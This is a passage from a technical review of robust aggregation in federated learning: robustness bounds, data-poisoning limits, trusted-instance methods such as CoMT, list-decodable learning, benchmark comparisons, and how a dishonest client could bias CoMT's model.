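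An earlier method, bucketing, averages clients' updates within random groups. Allouah and colleagues object that the benefit depends on how the groups are drawn. If 20 clients are paired, four faulty ones can corrupt four of the ten averages, which raises the faulty share from 20 to 40 per cent.

To compare rules in general, Allouah and colleagues give each one a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the honest updates and $F$ the rule's result. The coefficient is the smallest number for which

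$$\| F - \bar u \|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{K - f} \sum_{i \text{ honest}} \| u_i - \bar u \|^2$$

holds for all possible updates, honest or faulty. The sum measures how much honest clients disagree, so a rule may err more when they disagree more. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(K - 2f)$. With one faulty client in 100, that limit is about 0.01. The trimmed mean matches it, apart from a constant factor, while the coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum stay near 1 however rare faults are. That fits the digit test in which the median cost 18 points of accuracy although no client was faulty. With mixing first, the coefficient of every one of these rules falls to the order of $f/K$.

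The resulting guarantee for training assumes that the error surface is smooth, but it need not be bowl-shaped. The squared gradient of the honest clients' average error is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$ plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds, where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

No aggregation rule can get the error below the first term of the error formula from Farhadkhani and colleagues, $(f/K)(\zeta^2/\mu)$. Their proof compares two situations to show why. Suppose the model is a single number, four clients have data best fit by 0, and a fifth has data best fit by 4. If the fifth client is faulty, the right answer is 0. If the fifth is honest and one of the other four is faulty, the right answer is the average of three zeros and a 4, which is 1. The server receives the same five updates in both situations,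 so it has to give the same answer. The best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

In the second situation, the 0s and the 4 all come from honest clients, so $\zeta$ limits the distance between their preferred values, and the error grows with that distance. The constant $\mu$ describes how sharply the error surface curves. If the surface is nearly flat, the clients' preferred models can differ greatly even when their gradients are similar, so the same $\zeta$ allows a larger error.

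The argument also explains why the honest clients must be a majority. With four clients, two at 0 and two at 1,000, either pair may be the honest one. The updates alone cannot show which pair is right, though a trusted instance could. The honest clients agree perfectly either way, so $\zeta$ is zero, but the faulty pair can still make the answer wrong by any amount.

In this proof, the faulty client runs the training program correctly on the wrong data, so the limit applies to data poisoning, the milder kind of fault. Farhadkhani and colleagues then show that the trimmed mean with client momentum reaches an error of the same order even when faulty clients send anything they like. They conclude that protection against Byzantine clients is not excessive even if bad data is the only concern, because a defence designed only for bad data could not achieve an error of a lower order.

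Bounds of the same order can still differ by a large factor. With 17 clients, four of them faulty, the lower limit is about $0.08\,\zeta^2/\mu$, and the guarantee for the trimmed mean is about $17\,\zeta^2/\mu$, more than 200 times as much. The guarantee is proportional to the trimmed mean's factor $\kappa$ in Dhasade and colleagues' condition, which grows quickly as $f$ approaches half of $K$. With four faulty clients out of nine, the guaranteed error rises to $540\,\zeta^2/\mu$. The theorem requires only an honest majority, but a bare majority may be of little use in practice.

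The result also requires the gradient to be steep wherever the error is far above its minimum. Some problems that are not bowl-shaped meet this condition, but a neural network may not. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider only attackers who try to raise the overall error, not clients that try to teach the model one particular mistake.

### When every client holds some bad data

The results so far divide clients into honest and faulty ones. The second term of Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula, $q\sigma^2/\mu$, applies when a share $q$ of each honest client's examples may be corrupted in any way. The proof applies the same comparison of two situations to a single dataset, where a cluster of unusual examples may be corrupted or genuine.

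A method with two stages of trimming reaches this error. Each client computes a separate gradient for each of its examples and takes their trimmed mean. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the clients' results. The first stage is a client-side defence, so changing only the server's rule isn't enough for this kind of fault. This stage also requires a pass through the client's whole dataset in every round, which would be slow for a large network.

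Farhadkhani and colleagues do not state the permitted range of $q$, but their formulas imply that it must be below one half. Trimming removes a share $q$ of the values from each end, so nothing is left at one half. The guarantee for the second term contains the factor

$$\frac{6q}{1 - 2q}\left(1 + \frac{q}{1 - 2q}\right)$$

This is 2.7 when 20 per cent of each client's data is bad, 36 at 40 per cent, and about 3,700 at 49 per cent. Within that range, the result covers systematic errors, requires no verified examples, and still holds if up to $f$ clients are Byzantine.

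### How much disagreement the proofs allow

Both bounds assume that a single number $\zeta$ limits the disagreement between honest clients at every value of the model's parameters. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that even simple regression can violate this assumption. Suppose one client's gradient equals the model parameter $\theta$ and another's is always zero because its only example has a feature value of 0. At $\theta = 10$ the gradients are 10 and 0, and their average squared distance from the mean is 25. At $\theta = 100$ it is 2,500, and it keeps growing with $\theta$, so no fixed $\zeta$ is large enough.

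They therefore let the disagreement grow with the overall gradient:

$$\frac{1}{K - f} \sum_{i \text{ honest}} \| \nabla \ell_i - \nabla \bar\ell \, \|^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2 \, \| \nabla \bar\ell \, \|^2$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is an honest client's gradient and $\nabla \bar\ell$ the average over the honest clients. In the two-client example, $\zeta = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$ fit exactly. This more realistic assumption makes the limit on faulty clients stricter. No method can guarantee a bounded error unless

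$$\frac{f}{K} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

With $B^2 = 1$, fewer than a third of the clients may be faulty, so at most five out of 17, compared with eight when $B^2 = 0$. The unavoidable error also grows with $B^2$, in proportion to $f / (K - (2 + B^2) f)$. For four faulty clients out of 17, this factor is 0.44 when $B^2$ is 0, 0.8 when it is 1, and 4 when it is 2.

The same analysis explains why robust rules sometimes do better than the older theory predicted. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest clients, each holding a single different example, and three Byzantine ones. Training with the trimmed mean and mixing succeeded under four kinds of attack. The older theory gives no guarantee here because it requires a finite $\zeta$, but the new condition covers this case.

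Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, show how to partly avoid the stricter limit. In the regression problems they study, the counterpart of $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. With large enough batches, the requirement is again that fewer than half of the clients be adversarial. Some error remains at any batch size, because one shared model cannot exactly fit all the honest clients when their data follow different rules.

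However, their result for linear regression depends heavily on the assumption that every honest client's features have the same spread in every direction. All the clients' error surfaces then curve equally, which removes the differences in curvature that produced $B^2 = 1$ in the two-client example. The result shows that sampling noise need not lower the limit, but it does not help a federation whose clients measure quite different ranges of cases.

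### The conflict with learning from unusual clients

A rule that limits unusual updates also limits what the model can learn from unusual honest clients. In the example with five updates, mixing recovered the right answer because E's update was far from all the others. If E sends (0, 0) instead, it is closer to A, B and C than D is, so the server mixes E into their averages and leaves D out. Four of the five mixed updates become (1, 1), and every rule returns (1, 1). D, the specialist hospital, has no influence on this result, and even the plain mean, (1.6, 1.6), is closer to the honest average. If D were the faulty client, (1, 1) would be exactly right, and the server cannot rule that out from the five updates.

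Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, turn this difficulty into a general objection. Many robust rules accept an update if it is close enough to a reference, such as the other updates or the last model. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a participant who could set this test to accept every good update and reject every harmful one would already know enough to train a good model alone. Participants who have something to learn from the others must therefore accept some updates they cannot verify, which a dishonest client can exploit. Rules that test an update's effect on a participant's own examples have a similar limit, since participants with enough data to judge well have the least to gain from collaborating.

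Their experiments had 18 honest participants and two attackers who tried to replace the shared digit-recognition model with one whose parameters were all zero. They tested Multi-Krum, a limit on the length of updates, and a form of clipping centred on each participant's own update. When the participants' data differed, none of the three improved accuracy under attack. When the data were alike, the model learned, but the attackers still moved it towards their target. A stricter clipping limit slowed both the attackers and the honest participants. With a limit of 0.5, neither group made much progress in 50 passes through the data, while with a limit of 5, both progressed quickly.

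An experiment by Raynal and Troncoso shows how such damage can escape notice. Ten participants, two of them attackers, trained a network to predict diabetes. Its error rate settled at 32 per cent, as good as the best result in the study that the task came from. But the network had learned to answer "no diabetes" for every patient, so its error rate was the share of patients who had the disease.

Defenders of robust aggregation can reply that its proofs limit the total damage and don't guarantee that every harmful update will be identified. The two indistinguishable situations show that some damage is unavoidable. Raynal and Troncoso also stress that small manipulations add up over many rounds, but in a bowl-shaped problem the honest clients' updates counteract them. Suppose 18 honest clients each send a gradient equal to the model's distance from the right value, and two attackers each send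 a gradient of the maximum permitted size, 1, in the opposite direction. The model stops where the gradients cancel, at a distance of 2/18, or about 0.11, however long the attack lasts. Finally, none of the three rules Raynal and Troncoso tested uses nearest-neighbour mixing.

This reply is convincing for regression but weaker for neural networks, where the proofs guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, which doesn't ensure a good model. If all the parameters in a network with several layers are zero, no signal passes from one layer to the next, so the gradient for every connection is zero. Only the constants added at the output can still learn, and they come to reflect how common each class is. A network stuck at this point satisfies the guarantee but always gives the most common answer, as the diabetes model did. The evidence that robust aggregation works with neural networks is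 therefore mainly experimental.

### Recent tests with neural networks

Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 clients, using four robust aggregation rules (Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median). When clients had similar data and noisy single-example batches, these rules did much worse than plain averaging without client momentum, and about as well with it. With very different data and larger batches, the robust rules did worse than plain averaging even though no client was faulty, and momentum made almost no difference. When four clients were faulty, momentum helped under each of three attacks, but the rules still did worse than an ideal server that averaged only the honest clients. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern.

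A gap of this kind comes partly from protecting against faulty clients. Any rule that can withstand $f$ faulty clients must deviate from the plain mean for some sets of entirely honest updates, because honest updates can't always be distinguished from faulty ones.

H+, the method of Zuo and colleagues, narrows the gap by using a robust rule to choose clients instead of using the rule's result directly. The server first computes a reference, such as the median of all updates. It then compares a random segment of each update with the same segment of the reference and keeps the clients that match best. After repeating this with other segments, it averages the full updates of the clients that it kept every time. The comparison takes little computation because the segments together are much shorter than the model.

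The table gives the best test accuracy (%) for the more uneven of two data splits. The faulty clients sent random noise and had 20 or 40 per cent of the total weight.

| Dataset and faulty share | Median | H+ with median | Krum | H+ with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 59.5 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 58.5 | 63.2 | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 22.8 | 54.2 | 22.2 | 54.4 |
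| CIFAR-100, 40% | 24.0 | 53.3 | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20% | 21.6 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 54.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 40% | 23.4 | 51.4 | 25.9 | 51.4 |

H+ roughly doubled the accuracy on the two datasets with many classes. Most of the median's lost accuracy there must have come from how it combined honest updates rather than from the attack, because accuracy hardly changed when the faulty share doubled. The median alone matched H+, at 68 per cent, on the more even division of CIFAR-10 with a faulty share of 20 per cent.

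Random noise is one of the easier faults to recognise because it resembles no honest update. Zuo and colleagues report leading results under other standard attacks too, but H+ still evaluates clients by their similarity to a reference derived from their updates. It can therefore accept a faulty client that stays close to the majority or reject an honest client with specialised data.

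## When most of the data is corrupted

Advocates of robust aggregation and of CoMT disagree first about how much of the data is likely to be sound. The guarantees for robust aggregation hold only when fewer than half of the clients, or fewer than half of each client's examples, are bad. Han and Zhang designed CoMT for federations beyond that limit. They say such widespread flaws are common in deployed systems but give no measurements.

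Neither aggregation nor distillation can correct an error that all clients share. If every client sends an update of 1.5 when clean data would give 1, the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return 1.5. So does any other rule that returns the clients' common value when they agree. A rule that returned anything else would be wrong whenever the clients agreed on the correct value.

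Clients can also make the same error when their faults look different. Suppose each client fits a straight line to one feature, and its sensor adds a constant offset and some random noise. The offset moves the line sideways without changing its slope, but the noise flattens the line:

$$\frac{\text{fitted slope}}{\text{true slope}} = \frac{\text{variance of the feature}}{\text{variance of the feature} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

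A feature spread evenly between −1 and +1 has a variance of one third, so noise with a variance of 4.5 cuts the slope to 7 per cent of its true value. Five clients with different offsets all fit nearly flat lines, so the median of their slopes is also close to zero.

### The 2020 experiments

Han and Zhang tested CoMT on faults of this kind using two regression datasets, CPUSMALL and ABALONE, and two classification datasets, IJCNN and SUSY. They drew 60 per cent of each dataset for training, divided it equally among five clients and corrupted every client's data. A further 1 or 5 per cent of the dataset served as trusted instances. For SUSY they used 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, because more than 1 per cent would have been enough to train a good model without any other data. They tuned CoMT's penalties on another 10 per cent and tested on the rest. They repeated the sampling and corruption ten times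 and averaged the scores.

In the feature tests, each client's noise had its own offset and a variance that ranged from 0.5 to 4.5, or from 1.5 to 13.5 on SUSY. In the regression tests with corrupted target values, the mean of each client's noise could be positive or negative and was up to 2.5 times the average size of the true values. For classification, Han and Zhang selected 60 or 80 per cent of the labels for flipping, two thirds of them positive. They left the combination of bad features and bad labels to future work.

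The experiments compared CoMT with training on the trusted instances alone and with ordinary training on the trusted and corrupted data together. They also compared it with DUTI, which each client ran on its own data before ordinary federated training, and with two robust aggregation methods, the geometric median and RSA. The other baselines were single-machine methods for robust regression and classification, which each client ran separately before the server combined the results. Every baseline except the first had both the trusted instances and the corrupted data.

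The table gives the results of each test with the strongest corruption and the smaller share of trusted instances. The first four rows show R-squared and the last four show AUC.

| Dataset and fault | Clean data | CoMT | Trusted only | Ordinary training | DUTI | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUSMALL, features | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| ABALONE, features | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
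| CPUSMALL, targets | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| ABALONE, targets | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| IJCNN, features | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SUSY, features | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| IJCNN, 80% of labels | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| SUSY, 80% of labels | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

CoMT scored best in 43 of the 44 combinations of dataset, fault, severity and trusted share, and tied with trusted-only training in the other. As the feature noise on CPUSMALL grew, ordinary training's score fell from 0.64 to 0.18, while CoMT's stayed at 0.68 or 0.69. Its lead was much smaller when the target values were corrupted, mainly because that corruption did little harm to any method.

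### What the competing methods could have done

The geometric median scored almost the same as ordinary training in every row, and RSA scored the same as the geometric median. This is expected when all five clients are equally corrupted. It confirms that aggregation fails without a sound majority, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when one client in five has bad data, which is the case aggregation is meant for. Neither of Han and Zhang's papers includes such a test, so they leave open whether CoMT would match a median there.

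DUTI's low scores, which Han and Zhang take as confirmation that clients need to collaborate, could also reflect two other differences from CoMT. DUTI changes only labels, so it cannot repair corrupted features whether or not clients cooperate, and it penalises changes differently. Isolating the benefit of collaboration would have required running CoMT on each client separately. Joint repair gave a better model than solo repair in the example of two clients with six labels, which is a reason to expect some benefit, but the experiments do not measure it.

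The tuning data is a more serious problem. Han and Zhang describe corrupting only the training data, so the 10 per cent used for tuning was apparently clean. This amounts to about 5,000 clean examples on IJCNN, which had 500 trusted instances, and 5,000 on SUSY, which had 50. They report that training on more than 1 per cent of SUSY comes close to the score for clean data, so training on the tuning set alone could have produced a better model than CoMT did.

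CoMT uses the tuning set only to choose three numbers, which takes far less information than fitting a model, so a smaller set might have worked as well. But a federation that can verify 1% of its data doesn't have another 10% verified for tuning, and Han and Zhang did not test how CoMT performs when tuned on its trusted instances. The competing methods mostly used settings recommended in their own papers or based on the share of corrupted data.

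Trusted instances are also useful without CoMT if there are enough of them. With 5 per cent of instances trusted and the strongest feature noise, training on the trusted instances alone scored 0.67 on CPUSMALL and 0.87 on IJCNN, while CoMT scored 0.71 and 0.92. The gap was wider in the IJCNN label test, where the scores were 0.81 and 0.91. A federation that can verify 2,500 examples might reasonably train on those alone and ignore its corrupted data.

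### Reversing a ranking

Ordinary training on IJCNN produced a backward ranking. Reversing it gives an AUC of 0.88, almost the same as CoMT's 0.89. On SUSY with 80 per cent of labels selected for flipping, reversing the ranking raises the AUC from 0.22 to 0.78, which is better than CoMT's 0.75 and close to the 0.79 from clean data.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out why so much information survives. Let $a$ be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and $b$ the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. If the errors do not depend on the features within each class, any ranking satisfies

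$$\text{AUC}_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

While $a + b$ is below 1, the ranking that best fits the recorded labels is also the best one for the true labels. At 1, the recorded labels carry no information. Above 1, the factor is negative, and the ranking that best fits the recorded labels is the worst one for the true labels. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8, a ranking with a true AUC of 0.9 scores 0.26 on the recorded labels and its reverse scores 0.74, so training produces the reversed ranking. These labels are about as informative as labels that are 20 per cent wrong, but only if someone knows to reverse them.

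A few trusted instances can supply that knowledge. Fifty trusted instances from SUSY would include about 23 positives and 27 negatives, enough to estimate an AUC with a standard error of about 0.08. A score of 0.22 is more than three standard errors below 0.5, so the choice between the ranking and its reverse would rarely be wrong. A method that uses trusted instances only to make this choice is an obvious competitor to CoMT, but Han and Zhang's experiments don't include one.

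With 5 per cent trusted instances on IJCNN, ordinary training scored 0.26. Reversing its ranking gives only 0.74, well below CoMT's 0.91. But ordinary training in these experiments mixes the trusted instances with the corrupted data. The correct labels contradict the flipped ones and weaken the reversed ranking. Reversal would probably stay near 0.88 if the trusted instances were kept out of training. It would still trail CoMT slightly on IJCNN, and it would not help in the tests with 60 per cent of labels selected, where ordinary training already ranked examples in the right direction.

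Regression has a similarly simple correction. If noise has shrunk the effect of every feature by the same proportion, multiplying the model's predictions by one number and adding another will restore them. An R-squared of 0.18, compared with 0.71 from clean data, is what a model would score if its predictions varied only 14 per cent as much as they should. The 82 trusted instances on CPUSMALL would be more than enough to estimate the two numbers. Real noise probably shrinks some features' effects more than others, so this correction would recover only part of the loss. It would not improve the AUC in the IJCNN feature test, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, which rescaling does not change.

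### Inconsistencies in the reported results

The label tests cannot have followed the published description, because the datasets have too few positive labels. To select 60 per cent of the labels, with two thirds of them positive, Han and Zhang would have needed a dataset with at least 40 per cent positive labels. To select 80 per cent, they would have needed at least 53 per cent. IJCNN has too few for either test, since about 90 per cent of its examples are negative according to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019). SUSY's class counts in *Faster Support Vector Machines* (2018) give 46 per cent positives, which is enough for the 60 per cent test but not for the 80 per cent test.

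Even that milder test does not fit the reported score. Out of every 100 SUSY labels, it would flip 40 of the 46 positives and 20 of the 54 negatives. Then 20 of the 26 recorded positives and 40 of the 74 recorded negatives would be wrong. So $a$ is 0.77 and $b$ is 0.54. Their sum is well above 1, which should reverse the ranking, but ordinary training scored 0.64. Han and Zhang must have flipped fewer labels than they describe, or flipped them in other proportions.

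Other scores vary in ways that the corruption cannot explain. Training on trusted instances alone doesn't use the corrupted data, so the type of corruption should not affect its score. On ABALONE with 1 per cent trusted, it scored 0.09 in the feature tests and 0.34 in the target tests. On SUSY with 0.1 per cent, it scored 0.50 and 0.64. Yet the reported variances imply that scores typically varied by less than 0.01 between repetitions. Ordinary training on ABALONE under the strongest feature noise also got worse with more clean data, falling from 0.11 with 1 per cent trusted to 0.01 with 5 per cent. The random choice of trusted instances or noise apparently affected scores much more than the variances suggest, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

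Han and Zhang's 2019 results make the IJCNN gains look less reliable. With corrupted features and 1 per cent trusted instances, CoMT scored 0.72 on IJCNN, compared with 0.70 for trusted instances alone, 0.69 for a robust form of logistic regression and 0.68 for DUTI. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, it scored 0.73 and every competitor scored below 0.70. A year later, it scored 0.89 with 60 per cent of labels selected for flipping. The revised formula may account for some of the improvement, and so may tuning, since Han and Zhang mentioned no tuning set when they described the 2019 experiments.

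On CPUSMALL with 5 per cent trusted instances, CoMT scored 0.71 in both years. The score for training on the trusted instances alone rose from 0.38 to 0.67, although it should not have changed, and this reduced CoMT's lead from 0.33 to 0.04.

The 2019 tests on artificial data show the clearest advantage for CoMT. Han and Zhang generated 50,000 examples with ten features and gave the clients 50 trusted instances in total. In regression, CoMT scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with about 0.55 for the trusted instances alone. With 500 trusted instances, the gap narrowed, with CoMT at 0.99 and the trusted instances alone at 0.95 or 0.96. In the table for flipped labels, several variances and running times repeat exactly from one noise level to the next while the averages change, which suggests copying errors.

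None of these results come from an independent group, and the two papers disagree too much to establish how large CoMT's advantage is. They provide more credible evidence that trusted instances can help recover useful information from corrupted data, and that the benefit is largest when trusted instances are very scarce.

### Learning from a corrupted majority

Statistical theory independently supports that pattern. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) considered a dataset in which only a share $s$ of the examples comes from the distribution of interest and the rest may be anything, including examples an attacker made up. If $s$ is one half or less, no single answer can be guaranteed to be accurate, as with the two pairs of clients at 0 and 1,000.

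List-decodable learning can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. Suppose a quarter of the data is sound and the examples form four equal clusters, around 0, 10, 20 and 30. Any cluster could be the sound one, so the method lists all four means. The list stays short because each candidate needs a cluster containing a quarter of the data, and there can be only four such clusters. Bad examples inside the sound cluster can do little harm because they are close to the right answer.

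The learner then uses verified examples to choose an answer from the list. In this case, a single verified example near 20 is enough to choose. Charikar and colleagues named this combination of a large untrusted dataset and a small verified one the semi-verified model. With $m$ candidates, they expect to need about $\log m$ verified examples, because the chance that a wrong candidate fits the verified examples better than the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of verified examples. Choosing between a ranking and its reverse is the same procedure with a list of two.

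*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives a similar example. Suppose every item in a collection is either true or false, and the data establish only that all the items have the same value. Verifying one item then determines the rest. The paper's main theorem covers reviewers who each judge $r$ randomly chosen items. If the good reviewers make no mistakes and make up more than $1/2^r$ of all reviewers, a constant number of verified items is enough to recover nearly all the values. With ten items each, this threshold is one in 1,024. However, the theorem requires on the order of $n^r$ reviewers for $n$ items, or about $10^{30}$ for 1,000 items and ten judgements each.

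For classification, *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can find a good threshold rule when most crowd workers are adversarial and the others make only limited random errors.

For an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that the best answer on the list has an error of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$, where $\sigma$ measures how widely individual examples spread. If a fifth of the data is sound ($s = 1/5$), this is more than twice the spread. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) reports that the error in the field's typical results depends on the sound share but does not shrink as the number of sound examples grows.

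Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, removed this limit for one kind of data, a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction. They showed that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The list has a length $L$ of about

$$L = \exp\left(\frac{\log^2(1/s)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

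apart from a constant in the exponent, and the number of verified examples needed is about $\log L / \varepsilon^2$. Neither depends on the number of parameters. If a quarter of the data is sound and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, ignoring constants gives a list of about 2,200 candidates and 31 verified examples. Estimating the average from verified examples alone would take about 88 for 22 parameters, as in the IJCNN model, and four million for a million parameters. Semi-verified learning therefore has most to offer large models. But the theorem also asks for at least $e^L$ untrusted examples, which is far beyond any real dataset even in this easy case.

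Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, applied semi-verified estimation to federated learning without making a list. Their server treats each client's update as one example and looks for directions in which the updates vary unusually widely. It removes updates at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far out in these directions, until only a few such directions remain. It then combines two sources:

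$$\hat u = P\, u_{\text{trusted}} + (I - P)\, u_{\text{clients}}$$

Here $u_{\text{clients}}$ is the average of the remaining updates, $u_{\text{trusted}}$ is the average gradient on a small clean dataset, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the disputed directions. If half the clients send +5 for one parameter, half send −5, and all of them agree on the other 999, the server takes the update for the disputed parameter from the clean data and the other 999 from the clients.

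This division of labour makes better use of the clean data. If gradients have a spread of 1 along each direction, the average of 100 clean gradients with 10,000 parameters has a total error of about 10. Restricted to four directions, the error is only 0.2. According to Zhao and Wan, earlier methods that compared each client's update with a gradient from clean data had errors of the same order as training on the clean data alone. Their method tolerates any number of faulty clients, but its error grows as the share of sound clients falls.

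The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the clean data. An attacker who knew it could replace half the updates with their mirror images across the clean average. The two groups would then be equally far from that average, and no one could tell from the clean data which was genuine.

All these results assume that some of the untrusted data is sound. Some labels were correct in Han and Zhang's label tests, so the theory is relevant there. But in their feature tests, every training example had added noise, which makes $s$ zero, and the theory gives no guarantee. CoMT must have scored well in those tests because the noise was of a fairly simple kind that left part of the original relationship intact. Noise that an opponent had designed to destroy that relationship could leave nothing for trusted instances to recover. Han and Zhang say that how trusted instances improve the learned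 model is an open issue.

### Getting more from each verified example

Han and Zhang chose their trusted instances at random, but an expert could choose which examples to verify. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) shows that choosing can help a lot. Its algorithms test whether data follow a given distribution when nearly all of the sample is noise, and they rely on picking which examples to have checked. Random verified examples, as in the semi-verified model, would be less useful. The result concerns testing, so it does not carry over directly to training a model, but it fits the invented example of the wizards' school, in which two well-placed trusted instances revealed a bias that two others would have missed. Han and Zhang warn that real experts tend to pick typical examples that resemble one another, which would reduce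 the benefit of letting them choose.

*SAGE* (2026) works with few verified examples in another way. It classifies each remaining training example by its similarity to verified examples of clean and poisoned data. It learns how to measure similarity from a separate dataset, so it doesn't have to fit any parameters to the verified examples. The paper attributes the failure of two alternative approaches to fitting parameters on a verified set that is far too small. It also counts DUTI among the methods that need a substantial number of verified examples, and De-Pois, another defence, assumes 10,000 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. However, a clinic can't use SAGE on a newly discovered kind of error if it has no verified examples of that error.

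### Noisy labels across a hundred clients

The real labelling errors used in *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggest that such errors do not usually affect most of a dataset. Crowd workers mislabelled about 40 per cent of the images in the versions of CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N with the most errors. In Clothing1M, a million pictures with labels taken from the text of shopping websites, about 39 per cent of the labels are wrong. But corruption is not limited to labels, and a miscalibrated sensor can spoil all of a client's data.

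FNBench compares 18 methods on six datasets, five of images and one of news articles. Ten of the 100 clients take part in each round, or five on Clothing1M. In the tests with artificial errors, the share of wrong labels rises steadily from zero for the first client to 40 or 80 per cent for the last, with an average of 20 or 40 per cent, so there is no clear division between honest and faulty clients.

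The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results when the data is split so that clients have quite different mixes of classes. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds.

| Method | Symmetric, up to 40% | Symmetric, up to 80% | Pair flipping, up to 40% | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
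| Plain averaging | 62.7 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 73.0 |
| Krum | 27.6 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.7 | 41.0 | 54.9 | 64.0 |
| Median | 63.4 | 47.5 | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Geometric median | 64.3 | 46.1 | 65.6 | 75.7 |
| Co-teaching | 63.5 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 59.7 |
| FedNoRo | 71.3 | 57.3 | 72.4 | 81.4 |
| FedELC | 71.6 | 57.7 | 72.8 | 82.3 |

Robust aggregation beat plain averaging by at most three points and often did worse. Krum did worst because it keeps one client's model in each round and discards the other nine. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median scored 27.7 against 39.6 for plain averaging under the same division, with symmetric errors of up to 40 per cent. The geometric median was the most reliable of the four rules and roughly matched plain averaging on that dataset.

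FedNoRo and FedELC did best in this table. FedNoRo compares the clients' training errors class by class, separates the cleaner clients from the noisier ones and trains the two groups with different objectives. FedELC adds a step that gradually corrects the labels themselves, so it resembles CoMT but uses no trusted instances. Its lead over FedNoRo is small, and it shares some authors with FNBench. But when clients had similar data with human labelling errors, plain averaging scored 88.4 on CIFAR-10-N, the best of all 18 methods. On Clothing1M, every method scored between 67.3 and 71.8 per cent, and plain averaging reached 69.3.

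The benchmark does not test the conditions for which Han and Zhang designed CoMT. Even at the noisiest client, the correct label is the most common one in each class under both kinds of flipping, and the features are never corrupted. Jiang and colleagues also took most settings from the original papers instead of tuning each method, so some methods might do better if tuned.

FNBench leaves out methods that need a perfectly labelled dataset at the server, a requirement it describes as hard to meet. It therefore does not measure how much a few trusted instances would have added to plain averaging, FedNoRo or FedELC.

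## When a client does not report honestly

Another difference is that robust aggregation allows a faulty client to send anything, while CoMT relies on each client to repair its own data, compute its share of the model and vouch for its trusted instances.

Han and Zhang list "hacked / untrustworthy participating devices" among the causes of bad data, and in 2019 they suggested that their method could also clean up maliciously injected noise. But their experiments corrupt only the data, adding noise and flipping labels by a fixed random procedure, and all five clients then run the algorithm faithfully. Neither paper considers a dishonest teacher. The attacks described next are derived from the printed algorithm, not from a published test.

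### False contributions to the model

In each round of CoMT, the server forms one copy of the model, $\tau$, by adding up what the clients send:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda_w} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i} \alpha_i^k (x_i^k + \beta_i^k)$$

The server cannot check $s_k$ and sets no limit on its size. Suppose the model is a single number and $\lambda_w = 1$. Four honest clients contribute 0.7 in total and the fifth should send 0.2, which would make $\tau$ equal to 0.9. If the fifth client sends −3.7 instead, $\tau$ becomes −3.

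The fifth client can work this out from $\tau$, which the server broadcasts in every round. It can subtract its own 0.2 from the last value and learn that the others sent a total of 0.7. Once training has settled, that total hardly changes from one round to the next.

If a client told the same lie in every round of training, the honest clients would partly offset it, because $u$ pushes them harder the longer the two copies of the model differ. But after the last round, the server adds up the contributions once more to form the final model. A client could follow the procedure for all 2,500 rounds and lie only in this last message, when no other client can respond.

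The server forms the other copy, $\tilde\theta$, by averaging the changes that clients propose after looking at their trusted instances:

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{new}} = \tilde\theta + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

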